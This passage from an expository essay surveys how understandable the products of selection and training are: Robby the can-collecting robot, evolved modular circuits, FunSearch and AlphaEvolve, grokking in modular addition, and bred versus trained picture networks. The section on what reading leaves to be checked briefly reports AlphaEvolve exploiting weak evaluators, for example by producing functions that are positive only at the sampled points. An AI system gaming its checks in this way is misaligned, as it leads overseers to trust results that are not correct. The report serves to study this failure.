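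The table shows one way this last result can happen. In the ordinary grid, Robby is never inside a wall and never has walls on two opposite sides. Only 128 situations can therefore occur, and the other 115 entries have no effect on the score. Extra walls can bring 34 of these entries into use, and selection has never tested any of them. One is the 25th, which applies when Robby is on an empty square with walls to the east and west and nothing to the north or south. Its action in the printed genome is "stay put". A Robby that walks into such a gap will stay there until the session ends, because its situation never changes. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen do not trace the collapse to particular entries, so this may explain only a small part of it.

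Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen conclude from the example that evolution can produce designs "in principle beyond the understanding of unaided cognitive beings". That is a broad claim to base on one small robot. A patient reader can use the table to answer many what-if questions about a particular layout, such as the row of three cans. Questions about the average score are harder, because changing one entry alters the robot's path and therefore every situation it meets afterwards. A computer can answer them by running the changed table a few thousand times. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accept this, and say that a person and a computer together may understand what the person alone cannot. But a list of simulated scores provides only limited understanding, because it gives the effect of each change someone has tried without a general account from which to predict the effect of the next one.

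A strategy that is hard to explain also doesn't always have a large advantage. In their own runs, the evolved strategy scored 480 points and a hand-programmed one scored 440 (420 in their earlier paper). The 140-point gap in Mitchell's lectures is partly due to how simple she made her own strategy.

### Goals that share parts

Living things are also products of selection, yet biologists find modules in them at many scales, so selection does not always produce tangled designs. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, looked for conditions under which a genetic algorithm would produce modules.

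Kashtan and Alon evolved small logic circuits to compute a given function of several inputs. One such function takes four inputs, *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*, and outputs 1 when exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1 *and* exactly one of *z* and *w* is 1. When this goal stayed the same, evolution produced circuits that worked but had no clear parts. They then switched the goal every 20 generations between this function and a second one that differed only in using *or* instead of *and*.

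The two goals share their sub-goals. When the goal changes, a circuit that compares *x* with *y* in one place and *z* with *w* in another needs to change only the part that combines the two results, while a circuit that mixes all four inputs may need rewiring throughout, with only 20 generations before the goal changes again. Under the changing goals, circuits evolved modules that matched the shared sub-goals. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen note that such changes of goal can also make evolution considerably faster.

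This is a good argument against the idea that selection by itself produces tangled programs. The cans lay in different places each time, but Robby's task and the walls never changed, so a strategy could rely heavily on both.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen also varied Robby's conditions. They began with a grid whose opposite edges joined up, then added outer walls and later random obstacles. Learning became faster, but the population often lost its variety too early and never reached the best strategy for the main task. They also doubt that results from logic circuits carry over to behaviour, where a strategy can make use of its surroundings. However, their test took the robot through progressively harder worlds, whereas Kashtan and Alon's circuits had to switch back and forth between goals built from the same parts. The test therefore leaves open whether a suitable set of alternating tasks would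 give Robby a separable marker routine.

Modules can also arise without changing goals. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen cite work by Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson, who found that modules can be a by-product of selection against dense and long connections. OpenAI's sparse language models rely on a similar restriction. In both cases, people made the result easier to take apart without specifying what the parts should be.

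### Evolving source code

Robby's genotype is a list of digits, and random mutation replaces one digit with another. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since evolved ordinary source code, using a language model to make the changes. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues, 2023) describes their system, FunSearch. A person supplies a skeleton program with one function to be improved, and an evaluator that runs each candidate program and scores it. The system then repeats four steps.

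1. It takes a few high-scoring versions of the function from a store.
2. It puts them in a prompt, and the language model writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it. Code that crashes or breaks the rules of the problem goes no further.
4. The store keeps the new version with its score, for use in later prompts.

The language model performs both mutation and recombination, because it can combine ideas from the versions in the prompt. It does not have to be right very often, since the evaluator rejects its failures. The store holds several separate populations so that one early success does not displace all the other programs.

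One of the problems was to find large cap sets, which are collections of strings that contain no line. Each string has eight digits, all 0, 1 or 2, and three strings form a line if, at every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. FunSearch evolved a function that gives each string a priority, and the fixed skeleton went through the strings from highest priority to lowest, adding each one that did not complete a line. This produced a cap set of 512 strings; the largest known before had 496.

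The researchers also learned much more from reading the code than anyone can learn from Robby's 14th digit. In a related problem, whose solutions serve as building blocks for cap sets in many more dimensions, they noticed that an evolved function treated certain positions as interchangeable, which meant that the solution had a symmetry nobody had asked for. They then restricted the search to solutions with similar symmetries so that they could tackle larger cases. This helped raise the known lower limit on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

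AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) extends the same loop from single functions to whole programs. The language models usually propose edits, each consisting of a passage from the current program and its replacement. The evaluator can return several scores, and a single evaluation may take hours on many machines.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method multiplies pairs of numbers 64 times. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice, on blocks and then within them, brings the 4 by 4 case down to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The program it evolved was a search procedure, based on gradient descent, that produced this method as its output. Anyone can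 check the method by expanding the algebra, without reading the search procedure, but the check doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough.

AlphaEvolve also produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine with plenty of free memory but no free processor time cannot take another job, so its memory goes to waste. For each machine, let *c* be the share of its free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine the score

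score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and prefers the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal. Suppose that a job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on one machine, which gives −3. On another it would take half of the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, which gives −5.8. The rule prefers the first machine, where the job leaves the two resources in balance, even though the second has more memory to spare. One can see this from the formula and predict what would happen without the last two terms.

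According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Nobody could have worked out that figure from the formula alone, because it depends on which jobs arrive and which machines are free. The engineers therefore tested the rule in a simulator, including on recent workloads that had not been used to evolve it, and then measured its effect in use. They preferred it to a rule from a trained neural network partly because engineers could interpret it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

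### What reading leaves to be checked

Readable code can still exploit a weakness in its evaluator. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, saw this repeatedly when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. If a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at certain points, the search could find a function that was positive at those points and negative between them. People then had to write a stricter evaluator. A leap-year test that stops at 2099 has the same weakness, but here a reader who suspects an exploit can look for it in the code.

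A construction that works for every size the evaluator tested may still fail at the next one, and only a proof can show that it always works. For some of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve's output suggested a general formula, which the researchers then tried to prove with the help of other AI systems.

Other results need no general proof. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower limits of five Ramsey numbers. One of these, R(3,13), is the smallest number of guests at which any party must include either three people who all know each other or thirteen who are all strangers to one another. They raised its lower limit from 60 to 61 by finding one arrangement of 60 guests with neither group. A computer can check that arrangement whether or not anyone understands the program that found it.

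### Selection and material

Like source code, a string of 243 digits can describe a strategy that people understand. Mitchell encoded her own strategy this way, and although her string looks as meaningless as the evolved one, three short rules generate every entry that matters. Nobody has found a similar summary of the evolved string. The difference comes from how the entries were chosen. Mitchell started with the rules and filled in the entries from them, while the genetic algorithm kept any combination of entries that scored well.

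Selection accounts for that much of the opacity, at least when the goal is fixed and simplicity isn't rewarded. Kashtan and Alon's circuits show that changing the schedule of goals can reduce the opacity without changing what the circuits are made of.

Source code helps because a short passage can cover many cases. The job rule applies to every combination of free memory and processor capacity, whereas Robby's table needs one entry for cans to the east and west and another for cans to the north and south. A language model that has learned from programs people wrote also tends to propose code with named quantities and familiar structure, so much of the readability was there before selection began. None of these experiments varied only the material being evolved, and the job rule may also be easy to read because it is very short. An evolved program of several hundred lines, full of constants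 that happened to score well, could be much harder to read, closer to Robby's table.

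## A small network trained to do modular addition

Anyone can inspect the weights of a trained network, just as anyone can inspect Robby's 243 digits, but there are far more weights, and there is no key to what each one stands for. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network with more than 200,000 weights does modular addition. Theirs is one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, although other researchers have since disputed part of it.

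### A table with most of its entries missing

Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. If the modulus is 7, the only numbers are 0 to 6, and 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 is one more than 7. Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 113, so 100 + 50 = 37.

The network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind today's language models. It received two numbers and an equals sign as three symbols. An *embedding* turned each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. *Attention* then mixed these lists in proportions that depended on the symbols. The mixture went to 512 units, each of which put out zero if its weighted sum was negative. The network used the units' outputs to compute a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and chose the answer with the highest score.

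The network received each number only as a symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who had set networks similar tasks in *Grokking*, compared them to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. The full addition table for modulus 113 has 12,769 sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and held out the rest for testing.

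They also used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. None of this specified how the network should add. It could have brought the loss close to zero by memorising about 3,800 answers.

### Grokking

The network first memorised the training sums. By about 1,400 passes through them, it got them right but still did badly on the held-out sums. Neither result changed much for thousands of passes. Then, after about 10,000 passes, accuracy on the held-out sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

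Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps and named them *grokking*. In their most dramatic example, division modulo 97, a network got nearly all its training examples right in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed almost a million to do as well on examples it hadn't been trained on.

The delay depends on the training setup. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training sums, the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell together. In their experiments, less weight decay made the jump come later, and it never came without weight decay or a similar restraint. The division network eventually generalized without weight decay, so weight decay is not always essential. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*,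 found it in linear regression, which involves no neural network.

### Adding by turning

The trained network represents each number as an angle. For a modulus *p* and a whole number *k*, called the frequency, it maps the number *a* to the point (cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)) on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. When *k* = 1, the numbers are arranged around the circle in their usual order. When *k* = 2, each number is two places further around than the one before.

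To add two numbers, one adds their angles. Two school identities do this from the coordinates alone:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

When *p* = 7, *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *k* = 1, the number 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give (0.62, 0.78), the point for 1. Wrapping the sum from 8 to 1 needs no extra step, because 8/7 of a turn ends at the same point as 1/7.

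The network then scores every candidate answer *c* by how close it is to that point:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For a given candidate *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers, so ordinary weights can do this part of the calculation. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Sum |
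|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.62. Adding a second widens the gap to 2 against 0.40, because the wrong answers that score high at *k* = 1 score low at *k* = 2. A third frequency, *k* = 3, would give the right answer 3 and every wrong one −0.5.

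Extra frequencies matter much more with a modulus of 113, where a single frequency always gives two wrong answers scores of 0.998. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At *k* = 14, those two wrong answers are 8 places from the right one, but they score −0.990 at *k* = 35. Candidates 16 places away score above 0.96 at both frequencies, but their score is negative at *k* = 52. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5, the candidates 8 places away 1.4 and those 16 places away 2.6.

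The identities for *a* + *b* multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. This is awkward for a neural network, whose units multiply their inputs by fixed weights. Nanda and colleagues traced part of this multiplication to attention. An attention head uses the symbols to calculate a proportion for each number's position, then multiplies the information from that position by that proportion. In two of the network's four heads, the proportion and the information both followed waves of the same frequency, so the heads' output contained the products in the identities. The other two heads mainly strengthened the embedding.

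### Testing the explanation

The first clue was that everything in the network rose and fell in regular waves. Any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 can be written as a constant plus waves of 56 frequencies. Only six of these frequencies were strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five.

The identities also predict that if the network computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), the coefficients of its cosine product and its sine product should be equal in size and opposite in sign. Nanda and colleagues read these coefficients off the 512 units and found 44.8 and −44.8 for *k* = 41, and 44.6 and −43.6 for *k* = 14.

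Patterns like these could still be a by-product of some other mechanism. Dennett's DOG unit also had a readable role, but the network could work without it. To test this, the researchers removed parts of the network, or replaced them with the formula, and measured the loss on held-out sums.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 units with single-frequency formulas | Up 3 per cent |
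| Keep only the units' sine and cosine signals at the five frequencies | Down 50 per cent |
| Remove every other frequency from the scores | Down 70 per cent |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | Down 80 per cent |
| Remove the units' sine and cosine signals at the five frequencies | Up to 5.27, worse than guessing |

The original loss was already tiny, so the improvements make little practical difference, but they show that what the explanation leaves out slightly harmed the network's performance. The formula can replace the network, whereas Thompson and Layzell's simulation of the tone circuit never performed the circuit's task. The explanation is incomplete, since 79 units did not fit a single frequency well and the formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

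The researchers repeated the training four times from different random starting weights. Each network used the same method but a different set of three or four frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31. No frequency suits the task better than another, because with a prime modulus changing *k* only rearranges the numbers round the circle. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses. Similarly, the two-weight network could reach 3 as 1 × 3 or as 1.5 × 2.

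### The method forms before the jump

Once they knew the five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for them in copies of the network saved earlier in training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, which shows how well the trigonometric method would do alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed. A network that has memorised its answers hardly depends on them, so its excluded loss is low.

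| Passes | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the long middle period, when accuracy barely changed, the network was moving from memorised answers to the trigonometric method, but the memorised material still distorted its answers to new sums. Once the method was in place, weight decay removed that material and accuracy jumped.

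*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms of trained networks, describes this as competition between two mechanisms, one of which gets the same result with smaller weights. Experiments confirmed two predictions based on this account. A network that has grokked can lose its ability to generalise if training continues on too few examples, and a network trained on an intermediate amount of data may generalise late and only in part.

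The two measures are seriously limited as a warning system because the researchers found the key frequencies by analysing the finished network, then applied them to earlier stages of training. They could have tracked all 56 frequencies from the start only if they had already known to look for frequencies. Even then, they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

### The clock and the pizza

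Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and asked whether training always produces it. They trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention proportions. Fixed attention can add the two numbers' coordinates but cannot multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, yet both networks learned the task perfectly.

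Averaging the coordinates of two points gives their midpoint, which usually lies inside the circle. With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, the pairs 4 and 4, 3 and 5, and 2 and 6 all add up to 1 modulo 7. Their midpoints lie on a single line through the centre, at distances of 1, 0.62 and 0.22 from it. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

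The midpoint for 2 and 6 is on the opposite side of the centre from the other two, so the network has to treat both ends of a line alike. It does this with absolute values, which units that cut off at zero can easily produce. The score is approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and the second is the clock's score. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three pairs, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. A pair almost opposite each other on the circle therefore produces weak scores, and a little noise can change which answer scores highest. Using several frequencies helps here too, because at *k* = 2 the first factor for 2 and 6 is 0.90 instead of 0.22.

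Because the formulas differ, Zhong and colleagues could tell the networks apart in several ways. In one, they divided the spread of the right answer's score among sums with the same *a* − *b* by its spread among all sums. A low ratio means that the score depends mainly on the distance between the two numbers. The ratio was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

They also cut the fixed-attention network's embedding down to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. With only its main circle, the network got 33 per cent of sums right and failed completely at certain distances, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles it got 91 per cent right.

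The researchers could shift the outcome from pizza to clock by keeping more of the ordinary attention. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched, and some networks seemed to use both methods at once. The training examples were the same throughout, so the architecture strongly influenced which mechanism arose.

These two methods don't account for every network that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that mastered the task passed the researchers' strict test for a circular embedding. In networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and the researchers left the analysis of these to later work.

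### One method or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the weighted sums that reach the units, before the cut-off at zero, grouping units by frequency. If attention had already added the angles, the pattern across all pairs of numbers would be a circle. Instead, they found the pizza's disc in both kinds of network, including a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of trained networks, units in both kinds of network usually responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together.

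This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network begin the calculation in the same way. It also casts doubt on the role that Nanda and colleagues gave to attention. If little more than a sum reaches the units, most of the multiplication must happen at the units' cut-offs. The evidence from removing frequencies still holds, since it doesn't depend on where the multiplication happens. The contrast between 0.17 and 0.85 also holds, because it concerns the final scores, and networks that start alike can still differ in how much their scores depend on the distance between the numbers.

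But that measure alone cannot identify a clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied it to networks trained with several different learning rules and got values between 0.976 and 0.990, far above the 0.6 that Zhong and colleagues used as a dividing line. Each unit in those networks had separate weights for the two numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that keep the two numbers separate, and found that their units responded about equally at every distance without first forming the clock's circle.

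*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general description that covers all of these networks. It compares them to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus can't be factored the way 91 can be factored into 7 and 13, but each frequency can still narrow the choice to a group of candidates that are neighbours on its circle. In the example with modulus 7, the positive scores at *k* = 1 belong to 0, 1 and 2, and those at *k* = 2 belong to 1, 4 and 5, so only 1 is in both groups.

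If this description is right, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, a bound derived by McCracken and colleagues implies that four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. The networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed used three to five. McCracken and colleagues found logarithmic growth in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks as they increased the modulus. They could also replace the units in networks of up to four layers with combinations of waves, usually without losing accuracy, so waves seem to be common even in the deeper networks that rarely passed the test for circles.

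McCracken and colleagues liken clocks and pizzas to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. Whether they are one mechanism or two depends on what one wants to predict. The general description is enough to estimate the number of frequencies, but predicting which sums will fail when someone damages the network requires the pizza's extra factor.

### Why this network was easier than most

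Modular addition is unusually easy to check because the whole task has only 12,769 sums. A computer can run the network on all of them in a moment, so nobody needs to understand the mechanism to find out what the network will answer. Most useful systems have many more possible inputs.

The researchers also recognised the mathematics they found. Sines, cosines and the identities that combine them are long established, and Power and colleagues had already seen circles in the weights of networks trained on modular arithmetic. If the network had used a method unknown to mathematicians, the same measurements might have remained unexplained regularities. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight and every step of training, and conclude that the obstacle to understanding networks is their complexity,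 not a lack of access. Nanda and colleagues report that analysing even this small network took "significant amounts of manual effort".

The tests may also work less well on larger networks. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) reports that language models sometimes contain several groups of parts that do the same job, and that when researchers switch one part off, others may take over its job. Removing a part could then have little effect even though the model normally relies on it. Some models follow different procedures for variations of one task, so an explanation of one variation may not hold for another.

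Even for modular addition, knowing the method does not explain why training arrives at it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) separates the question of which mechanism a network has from that of why gradient descent produces waves at all, and treats the second as not fully answered. One puzzle is that a network with a single layer of units and no trained embedding learns every available frequency (56 for a modulus of 113), while one with a trained embedding or a second layer learns only a handful. McCracken and colleagues can produce this change at will but do not know why it happens.

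## The same picture from a bred network and a trained one

Gradient descent produced both the clock and the pizza, and much of the difference between them came from the architecture. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder, by contrast, bred a small neural network that draws a skull. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) later trained a second network to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them in very different ways.

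### Breeding pictures

A visitor to Picbreeder saw 15 images at a time, each drawn by its own network, and picked one or more as parents. The site copied the parents' networks with random mutations, combining them if the visitor had picked several, and showed the next generation of images. Visitors could publish an image they liked, and anyone could continue breeding from it.

The first networks were very small. A mutation could change a weight or add a unit or a connection, so the networks tended to grow. Visitors chose whatever interested them, with no predefined score, and could change direction at any time, so someone whose egg mutated into a teapot could start breeding teapots. Most networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

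Each network draws only one picture. Its inputs are a pixel's coordinates *x* and *y* (each from −1 to 1), the pixel's distance from the centre, and a constant. Its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture.

The units apply different functions, including sines and the bell-shaped curve 2e^(−*x*²) − 1. This curve gives 0.56 for both *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5. If the rest of the network receives *x* only through a unit that applies this curve, the left and right halves of the picture must be mirror images.

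A hidden unit, which is any unit between the inputs and the output, also produces one number for each pixel. Those numbers make a picture, so a researcher can see at a glance what the unit outputs for every input, of which there are 65,536 at the resolution Kumar and colleagues used.

### Two skulls

Kumar and colleagues first rearranged the bred skull network into regular layers without changing its calculation. They then made a second network with the same layers, gave it random weights and trained it on the finished picture for 100,000 steps. The loss was the average squared error over all the pixels.

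In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones. Some units showed the overall shape of the skull, and others its eyes, nose or mouth. The network contained only 24 distinct patterns, which other units copied forward from layer to layer. In the trained network, the two sides did not match until the output layer. Its hidden units showed fine, irregular patterns, few of which looked anything like a skull.

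The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. Similarly, one weight in the bred apple network swung the stem around the top of the fruit, whereas in the trained apple network a weight that changed the size of the fruit also changed the stem. Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed each network at its best and published the full set.

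They call the bred network's organisation a *unified factored representation*. It is unified because the network encodes a regularity such as symmetry once and reuses it, and factored because features such as the apple's size and the angle of its stem can change independently. In a *fractured entangled representation*, the network handles one regularity in several disconnected places, and features that should be independent affect each other.

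Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a simpler example, the V-shaped graph of *y* = |*x*|. A network that computes *k*|*x*| with *k* = 1 is unified, because changing *k* tilts both arms of the V together. A network that drew the same V with a separate weight for the slope of each arm would be fractured, because changing one weight would make one arm steeper than the other. If changing that weight also bent the other arm, the network would be entangled too.

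### Why the output does not settle the mechanism

A network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, like the one that illustrated backpropagation, computes the same function with weights of 2 and 3 as with 1 and 6. These two networks give the same output for every input, so they can be distinguished only by looking inside them or changing part of them.

| For an input of 1 | Weights 2 and 3 | Weights 1 and 6 |
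|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Value between the two weights | 2 | 1 |
| Output after adding 1 to the first weight | 9 | 12 |
| Output after one training step towards 7 | 6.26 | 6.74 |

The last row uses squared error and a step size of 0.01. Although the two networks start with the same behaviour, the same training changes them by different amounts.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this problem in deep linear networks, which stack layers of weights with no cut-offs or curves between them. They showed that two such networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar ones. Requiring a network to do well on new examples, or to tolerate noise in its inputs, does not determine its representation. The two small networks, for example, both multiply any input noise by 6, so they tolerate it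 equally well.

Requiring a network to tolerate noise in its *weights* does restrict the representation. If both weights vary randomly by small amounts, the average squared error in the output is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 13 for weights of 2 and 3, 37 for 1 and 6, and smallest, at 12, when both weights have the same size, about 2.45.

Networks with nonlinear units can also reach the same performance in different ways. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) compared thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks and found that networks that performed equally well could differ greatly inside.

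The result about noisy weights suggests one reason for the difference between the skulls. Picbreeder changed weights at random in every generation and showed the results to a visitor. If most of a network's mutants were blobs, the visitor had little to choose from, so selection favoured networks that still drew something interesting after a mutation. The trained network's loss measured only the picture that its current weights produced. Changing single weights therefore tested both networks on something close to what Picbreeder's visitors had selected for, but which training had never scored. Braun and colleagues' mathematics covers only linear networks, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

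### Was it the breeding?

The comparison covers only three pictures: the skull, the butterfly and the apple. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such orderly networks were common on Picbreeder, so these three networks are probably not unusual. But all three pictures came from small, orderly networks, so an orderly solution is guaranteed to exist for each of them, and nobody knows whether one exists for a photograph of a street.

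The bred network also never had to match a target. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, followed by something like a face and only later by a skull. The network trained by gradient descent had to match the finished picture from the start. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with its pictures as fixed targets and no people choosing. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. Extra size is only a hint of disorder, but it suggests that the fixed target was at least partly responsible for the trained network's disorder, and that gradient descent may not have been the main cause.

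Architecture and starting point matter too. The bred network grew from a few connections and stayed sparse, while the trained one started with random weights on every connection between neighbouring layers. When Kumar and colleagues tried to train the original sparse network from random weights, all three attempts got stuck before producing the skull.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried an intermediate approach, keeping the layered version's weights of 0 and 1 that encoded the bred wiring and training the rest from random values. This produced a partly organised network with many symmetrical units. They also got more orderly networks without the bred wiring by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others and retraining what was left. In one case, this pruning cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343. It worked best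 at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture.

Do and colleagues compared networks by changing each weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. Three standard methods of removing weights scored zero on all three pictures, while theirs always scored above zero. A weight that hardly affects the picture would also pass this test, so a high score does not necessarily mean single weights control meaningful features.

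Kumar and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Networks made only of ordinary units, which cut off at zero, were also disorganised. The network trained to draw the skull looked only slightly tidier when they examined combinations of units instead of single ones, and changing its weights in random combinations still distorted the image.

### Getting order from gradient descent

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, repeated the butterfly experiment and again found irregular units after ordinary training. They then added a second network to compress each hidden unit's picture into two numbers and reconstruct it, and included the reconstruction error in the first network's loss. Regular pictures are easier to compress, so this rewarded regularity without specifying which kind.

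Some of the resulting butterfly networks had clearly more symmetrical units, although they drew the insect's body slightly less accurately. Others did not improve, and the outcome depended partly on the random starting weights. A version of the method also helped networks learn division modulo 97. The typical network needed 98,000 steps to generalise with weight decay alone, and 8,000 with the extra loss. This study is not an independent replication of the original, because Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both.

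In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) gives a general account of when training produces such order. Freeborn argues that fragmentation is the default, because a deep network can fit its data in many ways and training usually finds a patchwork first. Once the patchwork predicts well enough, there is little pressure to unify it. Unification usually requires a strong preference for simpler solutions and a regularity in the data that training can discover.

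Modular addition met both conditions because its sums have a circular structure and weight decay penalised memorised answers. The skull is nearly symmetrical, but the pixel loss did not reward simplicity. Removing duplicate units and rewarding compressible ones each added a preference for simpler solutions and produced more order. These results fit Freeborn's account well, although neither group set out to test it.

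Kumar and colleagues say the trained network does not understand what it draws. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets a less demanding standard, under which a system understands something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction. By that standard, trained networks often understand their subjects, though their understanding is less unified than the kind science aims for.

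### Does the difference matter?

If both networks draw a perfect skull, their internal organisation matters only when something changes. Lehman and Stanley tested this by repeatedly fine-tuning networks on one part of the input towards a variation, such as opening the skull's mouth, and back to the original. They then measured how much the rest had deteriorated. The bred networks lost substantially less than the trained ones.

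The researchers deliberately chose variations that suited the unified networks, so the result does not show that such networks resist every kind of forgetting. In the |*x*| example, training towards a slope too far from the current one could still destroy the symmetry. The researchers also trained new networks to imitate the unified representations, and these networks forgot less too. This suggests that the representation itself reduces forgetting, rather than some other product of the breeding.

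### The hypothesis about large models

Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractured entangled representations may be common in large models, including language models, and may limit how well those models generalise, create and learn. This is a hypothesis, since their measurements inside networks cover only the three small pictures.

The argument about language models relies mainly on uneven behaviour. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. It may have had separate mechanisms for counting stationery and animals, or a single mechanism for adding that sometimes received the wrong numbers. We can't tell which from the answers alone.

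GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that this does not show its counting had become unified, because the trained network also drew the skull perfectly. That is a fair point, but it means that a model's failures can support the hypothesis without its successes counting against it. Only evidence from inside the models can test the hypothesis properly.

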